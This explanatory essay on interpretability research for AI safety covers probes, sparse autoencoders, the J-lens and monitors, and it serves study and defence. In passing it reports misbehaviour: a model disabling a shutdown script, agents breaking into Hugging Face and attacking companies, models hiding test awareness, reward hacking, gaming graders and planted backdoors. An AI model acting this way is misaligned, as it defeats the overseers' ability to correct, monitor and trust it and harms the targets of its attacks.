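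Long transcripts make agents even harder to study. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reported in early 2025 that people needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. AI agents can now do some of this work, as they did for Tigges and colleagues, but someone still has to decide which of the studied agent's millions of tokens and components matter.

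Researchers also disagree about what a circuit is. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that the field treats circuit boundaries as a technical detail when they are a central source of confusion. Without a rule for where a circuit ends, researchers can't be sure they have found or removed all of the circuit behind an attack.

### How to test a level

Causal abstraction tests whether a simple account of a network matches what happens inside it. The account must specify an intermediate step and the place in the network that holds its result. Researchers then copy the contents of that place from one run into another, as in activation patching. A patching experiment may show only that the output changes, whereas causal abstraction requires the output to change to the answer the account predicts.

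Take the question "What is the capital of the state containing Chicago?" The network answers "Springfield". For Miami, it answers "Tallahassee". Suppose researchers think that it first works out the state and stores it in a certain direction at a certain layer. They copy that part of the activation from the Miami run into the Chicago run. If the account is right, the network should now treat Chicago as if it were in Florida and answer "Tallahassee". The score is

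(number of swaps that give the predicted answer) / (number of swaps)

If the researchers try 100 pairs of cities and get the predicted answer for 90, the account scores 90%.

The network may instead have already found the capital by this layer, so that the copied part contains "Tallahassee" and not "Florida". This explanation could score just as well, because both predict the same answer to this question. To tell them apart, the researchers can copy the same contents into a question about something else, such as the state's postal abbreviation. The results in the table are invented.

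| Copied from the Miami capital question into | "It holds the state" predicts | "It holds the capital" predicts | Result in 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Chicago capital question | Tallahassee | Tallahassee | 90 as predicted by both |
| The Chicago abbreviation question | FL | IL | 80 give the equivalent of FL |

Both accounts score 90% on the first question, but on the second the state account scores 80% and the capital account at most 20%. A third account might still fit both questions, because a high score shows only that an account works for the inputs and alternatives the researchers tried.

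An account can also pass because the swap is too large. If researchers copy the entire activation at the last token, they may carry over the finished answer, and almost any account of the intermediate steps will appear to pass. A wide search can also produce passes by luck. If researchers try 1,000 places in the network, each with a 1% chance of passing this way, about ten will pass.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares such results to a neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. Similarly, probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything. The paper recommends testing each explanation against explicit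 alternatives and reporting how uncertain it is. A random network is a useful control at every level, including the representations that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer.

These precautions matter for agents too. Suppose researchers copy an internal state from a simulated hacking exercise into a run against a real company, and the agent attacks. The state might represent "this target is simulated" or "I have permission", because both are usually true in exercises. To tell them apart, the researchers need runs against a real company that has agreed to a security test and a simulated company that is off limits. If copying the state from the run against the consenting company also makes the agent attack, permission is the better explanation, and developers should work on how the agent judges its authority.

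### The workspace, a middle level

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* described a level between individual neurons and a model's overall character. This level consists of the few concepts that the model is ready to put into words at a given moment. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory in which many separate processes run in the brain, and a thought becomes available for speech and reasoning when it enters a shared workspace. A plain-language companion, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), contrasts a deliberate shopping plan with the unnoticed processing that controls posture.

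The researchers find these concepts with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer ℓ, they measure how a small change in the activation at one token *t* affects the final layer at that token and every later token *t*′. They average the effects over tokens and 1,000 prompts:

*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_{final,*t*′} / ∂*h*_{ℓ,*t*}

They then apply this matrix to an activation and pass the result through the model's own last steps:

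lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* norm(*J*_ℓ *h*))

Here norm rescales the activation, *W* converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later.

Apart from the rescaling, the J-lens gives each word a direction. In the toy network, suppose raising the first entry by 1 raises the later score for "secret" by 1.5, 0.3 and 0 on three prompts, an average of 0.6. If the average for the second entry is 0.8, the direction for "secret" is (0.6, 0.8), and "password", at (5, 5), scores 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7. Unlike a probe, the J-lens needs no labelled examples, because it gets its directions from how changing the entries affects the model's scores for later words.

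In one demonstration, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 without writing it down while copying a sentence about a painting. The model wrote only the sentence, but the lens showed "nine" at some layers and "seven" at later ones.

To test whether these directions affect what the model reports, the researchers asked it to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When they swapped the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

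They then split the model's full representation of each concept into a combination of up to 16 J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part contained only 6–7% of the representation's variation, yet swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size. When the researchers also held the relevant J-lens values fixed, so that swapping the remainder couldn't change them indirectly, the remainder had no effect.

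This is close to a causal abstraction test, although reaching the top five is easier than matching the exact answer. It also includes the kind of explicit alternative that Méloux and colleagues ask for. The result is partly guaranteed, because the researchers chose the directions for their effect on words. It is more surprising that the model could still speak fluently without these representations but struggled with complex reasoning it didn't write out.

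In alignment tests, the J-lens showed words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" that were not explicit in the model's output. It also showed "fake" and "fictional" when the model seemed to recognise a test, and removing those representations sometimes exposed harmful tendencies. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) give fuller descriptions, but unlike the J-lens, they use a second model, which can make up plausible details.

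Its readings still require careful interpretation because many concepts don't correspond to a single token, and the readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that groups similar activations, computes a matrix for each group, and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, this version revealed intermediate steps of reasoning more reliably.

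A better lens won't reveal information that the model uses without bringing it into the workspace. In one experiment in the workspace paper, the model correctly continued a passage in the past tense, but "past" appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked when the events took place. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes a similar case as two routes for the same fact, one for automatic language processing and one for report and flexible reasoning. The lens might therefore show no sign of an attack that an agent carries out from something like habit.

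The lens could also raise false alarms. When researchers told a model to ignore a concept, the concept appeared more often than when they gave no instruction. A monitor that searches for "attack" might therefore flag an agent because its instructions forbid attacks.

On the workspace account, a model reasons with concepts it might later express, so training what it would say could also change how it reasons. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens. Removing those representations reversed most of the improvement. This links an account of the internals to a change in behaviour more directly than most interpretability work does, but developers would still need to compare the method with training directly on good behaviour.

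### Which safety jobs need which level

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to decompose models completely. Lindsey reports that it now also studies model cognition at several levels of abstraction. This makes sense because the useful level depends on the decision someone has to make.

Developers can detect a known harm with little more than a direction and good labels. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used no labelled examples and instead chose neurons from descriptions of what makes them fire and what they write. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually less well than trained classifiers. They could be most useful soon after a new kind of attack appears, before anyone has collected enough examples to train a probe. For steering, neurons worked about as well as trained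 methods, so working at the neuron level gives developers no clear advantage there.

After an attack, investigators need to know which belief, goal or instruction to change. The workspace and the model's lasting tendencies bear more directly on that question than individual neurons do, and investigators can test their answer with reruns. To prevent the next attack, or harm from interactions between agents, developers often have to work on the whole system.

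Auditing is the best reason to study models at the lowest levels. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, and developed methods that find planted behaviours by examining the weights. Unlike with tools that read activations, examiners don't have to reproduce the situation that triggers a problem, but they do need the earlier version of the model. Nobody yet knows how well these methods would find a problem that arose by accident.

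The same comparison can test "unlearning", a safeguard some developers use to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, such as how to attack computer systems. Shone and Dunlap examined public models trained this way and found that most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it. A developer who tested only the models' answers could conclude that the knowledge was gone and release the weights to people who could recover it.

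## How long a finding takes to become a safeguard

Shone and Dunlap's finding about unlearning can protect people only if developers turn it into a routine check and hold back the models that fail it. Neel Nanda voiced the suspicion behind the finding in July 2025, when he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that the field of unlearning should rename itself the field of knowledge suppression. Shone and Dunlap published their evidence from neurons sixteen months later.

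A finding usually has to go through five steps to become a safeguard. Researchers discover something about a model's internals, build a tool that other people can run, and validate the tool on a current model. A developer then starts using the tool regularly, and someone eventually changes a decision because of its results. Research papers mostly cover the first three steps, so the last two are harder to date.

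Validation often weakens the original claim. A few years ago, David Bau's research group edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model's directions to the tower also led to Rome, so the edit seemed to have replaced one stored fact with another. Nanda explained to Wiblin that such an edit can instead add a very strong new association and leave the old one in place. If someone mentioned the Eiffel Tower to an edited model and then asked where Barack Obama was born, it would answer "Rome".

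### Dating the steps for probes and SAEs

The table gives approximate public dates for two tools.

| Step | Probes | Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | April 2024: a simple probe detects a planted trigger | October 2023: an SAE finds readable features in a one-layer model |
| Tool | 2025: researchers build probes for several kinds of deception | 2024: companies train SAEs on much larger models |
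| Validation | By January 2026: Anthropic and Google DeepMind test monitors against attackers | March 2025: weak results on practical tasks, but success in finding a hidden goal |
| Regular use | By October 2026: first layer of OpenAI's internal monitoring | From September 2025: one of several tools in audits |
| Changed decision | Which sessions get a closer look | How far to trust a set of alignment tests |

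For probes, the first and last dates are 30 months apart, or 21 months if the count stops at the systems that Anthropic and Google DeepMind described in January 2026. Both figures are rough because a company may use a tool long before publishing anything about it. They also depend on where the count begins. In 2016, Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio proposed fitting linear classifiers to a network's activations, so the basic technique took about a decade to be used for monitoring agents.

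The mathematics probably caused little of this delay. In 2024, developers had few examples of agents misbehaving spontaneously, so researchers had to plant the problems they wanted to detect. Nanda, Smith and colleagues point out that newer models show reward hacking, evaluation awareness and hints of scheming that earlier ones did not, which gives researchers real behaviour to study.

A new application can come quickly once the method and the examples exist. Goodfire published its reward-hacking probes on 17 September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face break-in, which Goodfire cites as a stark case of the problem. It reportedly introduced monitors for hacking on Kimi K3 in October. Some of that work may have begun before the break-in, but the pace is much faster than in the years after 2016.

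### What happened to sparse autoencoders

Researchers had higher hopes for SAEs at first. In the small model that Anthropic studied in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, according to Cammarata. A score of 0 means the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about what the neuron did. SAE features from the same model were much easier to label. Google DeepMind's team took up SAEs in the hope that they would provide a readable version of any activation, which would have made many other problems easier.

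Nanda, Smith and colleagues spent much of 2024 on SAEs and now think they measured progress badly. They tracked how accurately an SAE rebuilds activations for a given number of active features. They could improve this score but didn't know how much accuracy a safety application would need.

A small example shows why the score can mislead. Suppose an activation contains 10 units of "programming" and 1 unit of "this is a trick", along perpendicular directions. An SAE trained with λ = 2 gives a concept of true strength *s* the strength *z* that minimises

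(*s* − *z*)² + 2*z*

The best *z* is 9 for "programming" and 0 for "this is a trick". The squared error is 1² + 1² = 2, while the squared length of the activation is 10² + 1² = 101. The SAE therefore reproduces 98% of the activation but drops "this is a trick", the only part that a safety monitor needs.

The team learned more from practical tasks. They were mostly wrong in predicting that a detector made from a few readable features would rely less on accidental cues and therefore hold up better on unfamiliar data. SAEs also did poorly at unlearning, but they were good at discovery, and revealed features that activate when a model recognises a person or place it knows facts about. Steering with those features could make a model invent facts about unknown names or answer easy questions with "I don't know".

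As a result, Google DeepMind's team gave SAEs a lower priority about a year and a half after the first promising paper. Other researchers kept developing them for discovery. In the June 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson of Anthropic's fellowship programme presented turn-averaged SAEs, which work on a whole turn of a conversation instead of a single token. That could suit agents, whose transcripts are too long to examine token by token.

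Researchers may also have adopted SAEs partly because of a mistake. One well-known piece of evidence for superposition was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in an image model in 2019. The circuit appeared to spread a car feature across unrelated dog neurons for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of the same kind. Other evidence, including experiments on tiny networks, still supports superposition, but the field relied for years on an example that a direct check could have called into question much earlier.

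### A tool that reached an audit before publication

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) came into use faster. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the method on 7 May 2026, but Anthropic had already used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. The NLA helped diagnose problems and revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't write this down. In a separate benchmark, AI agents with NLAs investigated a deliberately misaligned model more successfully than agents with other tools, and could succeed without the model's training data.

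Anthropic could move this quickly because the researchers who built the NLA worked alongside the model's auditors. But the NLA had not been fully validated. Its rate of false signals in ordinary runs was unknown, which weakened its evidence about the attacks by Claude Mythos 5 later that year.

Publishing the method also didn't make it available everywhere. Two months after the paper appeared, agents broke into Hugging Face. Henry found that neither OpenAI's report on the break-in nor METR's mentions interpretability. METR and Redwood Research had only six days on site, and even with access to the main model, they would have needed an NLA trained for it. Henry attributes the omission partly to how new the tools for this kind of episode are.

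### Two teams change their priorities

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks almost completely. It now starts with a goal that matters for future models, such as stopping them from acting differently in tests. It then looks for a proxy task, which is a measurable version of the problem in a current model. Nanda, Smith and colleagues look for another task if success on the first wouldn't convince them that they had moved closer to the goal.

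They also recommend trying the simplest method first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a terminal and learned that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The team thought a drive for self-preservation might be involved, so they read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was only trying to finish the maths. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over the task, it always complied. They ended the project there, without using any white-box method.

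In the post, the team says it wants its work to pay off within about ten years. It particularly values results within two to five years because human-level AI might arrive that soon. The researchers would keep short feedback loops even if they expected to have 20 years, because they think long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps that someone can check. For exploratory work, they try to learn within two weeks whether an idea is promising.

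Anthropic's team made a similar announcement on 3 December 2026. Lindsey explains that the team had mainly pursued a complete account of how networks work, but now favours research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team wants to catch misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does some basic research on how models think and how training on one kind of task affects their behaviour elsewhere.

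The two announcements differ less than their time limits suggest. Ten years is the longest that Google DeepMind's team is willing to wait, while Anthropic's team now puts much of its effort into work on a timescale of 6 to 18 months. Both teams also leave room for curiosity-driven research. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the Google DeepMind programme, Nanda denied that the team now does only applied work and said that such research can be very powerful.

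They disagree mostly about when to introduce an objective test. According to Nanda, Smith and colleagues, Lindsey finds such tests useful at the end of a project but not much help during it. For example, his team began steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 after wondering what would happen if the model thought it was in real use. In another project, researchers he supervised spent a month or two asking what a model's "Assistant" character is before they found a direction that might protect it against manipulation. Nanda, Smith and colleagues consider this approach successful but think it benefits from unusual access. Anthropic's researchers can be the first to examine a new model and can read its private training records, so exploring without a fixed task is more likely to turn up something important.

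### The case for waiting longer

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the older programme in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a few days after Google DeepMind's announcement. He argued that the field was still making progress towards full understanding, which would help most where two explanations fit the same outward behaviour, as when a model might be scheming. He also expected this understanding to carry over to future models better than methods that happen to work on current ones.

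Gao's own evidence came from small models that his team had trained with most of their weights set to zero. This leaves few connections, so the circuits for simple tasks are much smaller and easier to follow than in an ordinary model. Nanda, Smith and colleagues acknowledge progress on networks of this kind but see no sign that the techniques will become efficient enough to use on the most capable models. They say they can't rule out that the ambitious programme could succeed with more time and money, and they want it to continue alongside other approaches.

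A more general argument for basic research is that major discoveries rarely have a known use in advance. Japanese biologists who reported strange repeats in bacterial DNA in 1987 weren't trying to edit genes, but the repeats led to CRISPR gene editing. A funder who had demanded a medical application within two years would have stopped the work. But it took until 2012 for researchers to turn CRISPR into a gene-editing tool, and until 2023 for regulators to approve the first treatment that used it. The example also leaves out the curious observations that never led anywhere.

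Critics also see a risk in combining the two approaches. Work on a model's internals usually takes more effort than prompting or reading transcripts. If researchers must justify it by beating those methods on a practical measure, they may abandon work that teaches them about models but doesn't yet perform better. Eventually, they may count only improvements on the measure as progress. NLAs show how a method could then fall short both in explaining models and in practical use. Researchers can't trace a phrase in the description back to a particular part of the activation, so the method explains little about the mechanism. The phrase may also be invented, which makes the method risky in a monitor.

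The record of SAEs partly answers this objection. SAE research continued after practical tests showed that simpler methods were better for detection but SAEs were useful for discovery, and researchers could then concentrate on discovery. A proxy task can also measure understanding itself, as in the exercise where teams had to find a model's hidden goal. But the critics still have a point about timing. If developers had insisted in early 2024 that SAEs beat ordinary probes at detection, they might have dropped SAEs before anyone showed what they were good for.

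A reader commenting on the post by Nanda, Smith and colleagues complained that much of the safety field no longer tries to solve misalignment and instead collects evidence that might persuade politicians. The reader saw pragmatic interpretability as a further step in that direction, though a more principled one. This concern is a good reason to check that a proxy task still represents the original problem, but a weak reason to abandon proxy tasks, because researchers who aim directly at the whole problem also need a way to tell whether their work is succeeding.

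### Counting in model generations

In 2025, Amodei set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. That July, Nanda told Wiblin that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead, because researchers wouldn't achieve it before competition pushed companies to deploy human-level AI. He now thought interpretability had a high chance of being moderately important, rather than a low chance of being enormously important.

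With 2027 about to begin, Anthropic is some way from the goal. According to Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese article about Lindsey's update, Anthropic's researchers say that current white-box monitoring isn't reliable enough to be a main line of defence, but that it is useful for catching problems that black-box monitoring may miss.

The models have meanwhile been improving faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably comes from AI's help with the research. If safety tools took as long to build as before, the models would change about twice as much while each tool was being built.

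It may therefore be more useful to count generations of models than months. As an illustration, suppose a tool takes *T* months to get from discovery to deployment, and a new model appears every *G* months. The tool must carry over

*n* = *T* / *G*

generations. If *T* is 12 and *G* is 4, *n* is 3. If AI makes both kinds of work *k* times as fast, then

*n* = (*T*/*k*) / (*G*/*k*) = *T* / *G*

and the number stays at three. AI assistance reduces the number only if it speeds up the safety work more than it speeds up the release of new models.

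Some parts of the safety work may hardly speed up at all. A company may need several months of real use to measure false alarms, and managers may take time to agree on what should happen after an alert. Let *R* be the months of research that AI can speed up and *W* the months that it can't. Then

*n* = (*R*/*k* + *W*) / (*G*/*k*) = (*R* + *kW*) / *G*

so the fixed part counts for more as *k* grows. The table uses invented numbers, with *W* = 4 in the last two rows.

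| What AI speeds up | Tool takes | New model every | Generations to carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 months | 4 months | 3 |
| Both, twofold | 6 months | 2 months | 3 |
| Models only, twofold | 12 months | 2 months | 6 |
| Tools only, twofold | 6 months | 4 months | 1.5 |
| Both twofold, but 4 months of the tool's time stay fixed | 8 months | 2 months | 4 |
| Both fourfold, but 4 months of the tool's time stay fixed | 6 months | 1 month | 6 |

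New models have their own delays, such as long training runs and safety tests, which would bring the number back down. A company can also increase *G* directly by waiting to release a model.

By this count, Anthropic's window of 6 to 18 months covers 1.5 to 4.5 generations, and Google DeepMind's limit of ten years covers 30. If a tool has an 80% chance of still working after each new generation, it has about a 51% chance (0.8³) of lasting three generations, a 26% chance of lasting six, and about a 0.1% chance of lasting 30. Gao would presumably reply that a true account of how networks compute has a much better chance than 80%. At 99% per generation, it would have a 74% chance of lasting 30. The case for long-term research therefore depends heavily on how well its results carry over to new generations, which nobody has measured across that many.

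What has to carry over to a new model also depends on the method. A developer can refit a probe on each new model if the labelled examples are still relevant, so only the procedure and the data have to last. SAEs and NLAs have to be trained again for each model, which takes more work. An explanation of one model's behaviour may go out of date fastest. Anthropic published its assessment of Mythos 5's attacks in September 2026 and released Mythos 5.2 in November. The explanation could still improve later training, but a developer couldn't assume it also described the newer model.

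New generations of models might even be easier to interpret. Cammarata reports that almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, were easy to interpret. Ordinary design improvements raised the share to between 99% and 100%, with the same model size and training data. This was a side effect, since engineers had introduced the improvements to help deep layers learn. The finding is about image models, but if language models develop in the same way, some tools could work better on later generations.

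### When written reasoning reveals less

The other source of time pressure is the decline of the easiest alternative, which is reading what models write before they act. Safety researchers have relied heavily on this method, and Nanda told Wiblin that it was "so convenient, yet it is also very fragile". What models write was never a complete record of their reasoning. In one study Nanda took part in, researchers asked models to compare two chemical elements and then swapped the order of the names. Some models gave inconsistent answers, and their stated reasons never mentioned the order.

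Nanda thinks requiring a model's written reasoning to be complete is too strict, and asks instead whether the model could do something dangerous without revealing it in the text. On a hard task, a model may have to write down its intermediate steps because it can't do all the work silently. This protection weakens as models can do more without writing. Lindsey sees signs of this in Claude Mythos 5.2's ability to solve problems silently, and in OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

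In both cases, a monitor that depends on the text has less to read. Neither finding shows that the models hide harmful plans, since a model may skip writing out the steps of a sum because it no longer needs them.

Suppose a text monitor catches 90 out of 100 attacks, and a probe catches half of the other 10. The probe adds 5, for a total of 95. If the text monitor later catches only 70 and the probe still catches half of the rest, the probe adds 15, but the total falls to 85. Judged by what it adds to the text monitor, interpretability would look three times as valuable, even though the whole system would be less safe.

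The probe might also get worse. Developers often label its training examples by having people or language models read transcripts. If a model stops writing about its plans, these readers will label more attacks as harmless, and the probe will learn to repeat their mistakes. Developers could reduce this problem by labelling examples from records of what the agent did, or by collecting accurately labelled examples now, while the written reasoning is still informative. Collecting them now would help only if examples from an older model also work for newer ones, which is also uncertain.

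### AI systems that do the research

Automated interpretability is the best hope for turning discoveries into tools faster. AI agents already label neurons in bulk. Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent choose which neurons to use as detectors in some of their experiments. Sina reports that Anthropic's research agents have also made early progress in finding the components behind some alignment problems.

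In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda forecast that neither interpretability nor black-box methods would provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence without substantial breakthroughs. He named research by AI systems that are not yet superintelligent as one possible source of such breakthroughs, so automated research is one of the few developments that could overturn his forecast.

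Agents produce explanations much faster than people can check them. Suppose an agent labels a million neurons and 5% of the labels are wrong. If researchers check a random 500, they can estimate the error rate to within about two percentage points. But about 50,000 of the unchecked labels are wrong, researchers won't know which ones, and an important circuit may depend on one of them. Proxy tasks help because an agent can test an explanation by using it to predict what an intervention will do. But an agent prone to reward hacking might exploit the grader of an interpretability benchmark instead of explaining the model.

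A related problem is which model should do the interpreting. The most capable models would presumably write the best explanations, but their honesty is in doubt. An older, weaker model that people have studied for longer might be easier to trust. In November 2026, tsogt's *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy* argued that weaker models can interpret larger ones. It relies on the platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that different networks come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways. If that is right, a small model may already have most of the concepts it needs to describe a larger one.

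The post compares the task to a party game where players describe a secret word using a vocabulary of only 33 words. Players can often convey "chocolate" or "salt" with simple clues. A weaker interpreter might similarly describe familiar concepts but struggle with one that only the larger model has, such as a new method of attack. Researchers could test this by planting such a concept in a large model and checking whether a smaller one describes it correctly.

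METR's estimate also concerns well-specified tasks, and much of interpretability isn't well specified. An agent can tell whether a program passes its tests, but if it is asked to explain why a model attacked a company, it has no known correct answer to check against. AI may therefore speed up the development of new models more than it speeds up the work of explaining them. Better proxy tasks could narrow that gap, so Google DeepMind's approach may matter even more for automated research than for research done by people.

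### Goodfire inside OpenAI

Getting access to a model can delay a tool as much as the research does. Outsiders can fit probes to models whose weights are public, as Goodfire did in its work on reward hacking, but only the developer can read the activations of a closed model. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announces a pilot in which Goodfire, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce will evaluate the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of its models from inside the company.

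The pilot could shorten the step from tool to validation, since Goodfire may no longer have to use open models to guess how its methods would perform on OpenAI's. How much it helps will depend mainly on whether Goodfire's staff can run their own experiments on activations or only examine results that OpenAI provides. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had said he would grant.

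The Information reports that Goodfire and OpenAI have also discussed an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during the talks. An inspector that hopes for such a deal has a reason to avoid embarrassing OpenAI, but also a reason to show that its tools work. OpenAI's protocols for the pilot include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which may reduce the first incentive.

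The programme is too new to have a public record of results. The most useful evidence would be a case, with known dates, in which Goodfire found something in a model's activations that was not apparent from the transcripts, and OpenAI changed a monitor or postponed a release because of it. Outsiders may learn of such a case late, because OpenAI can ask the assessors to delay publication.
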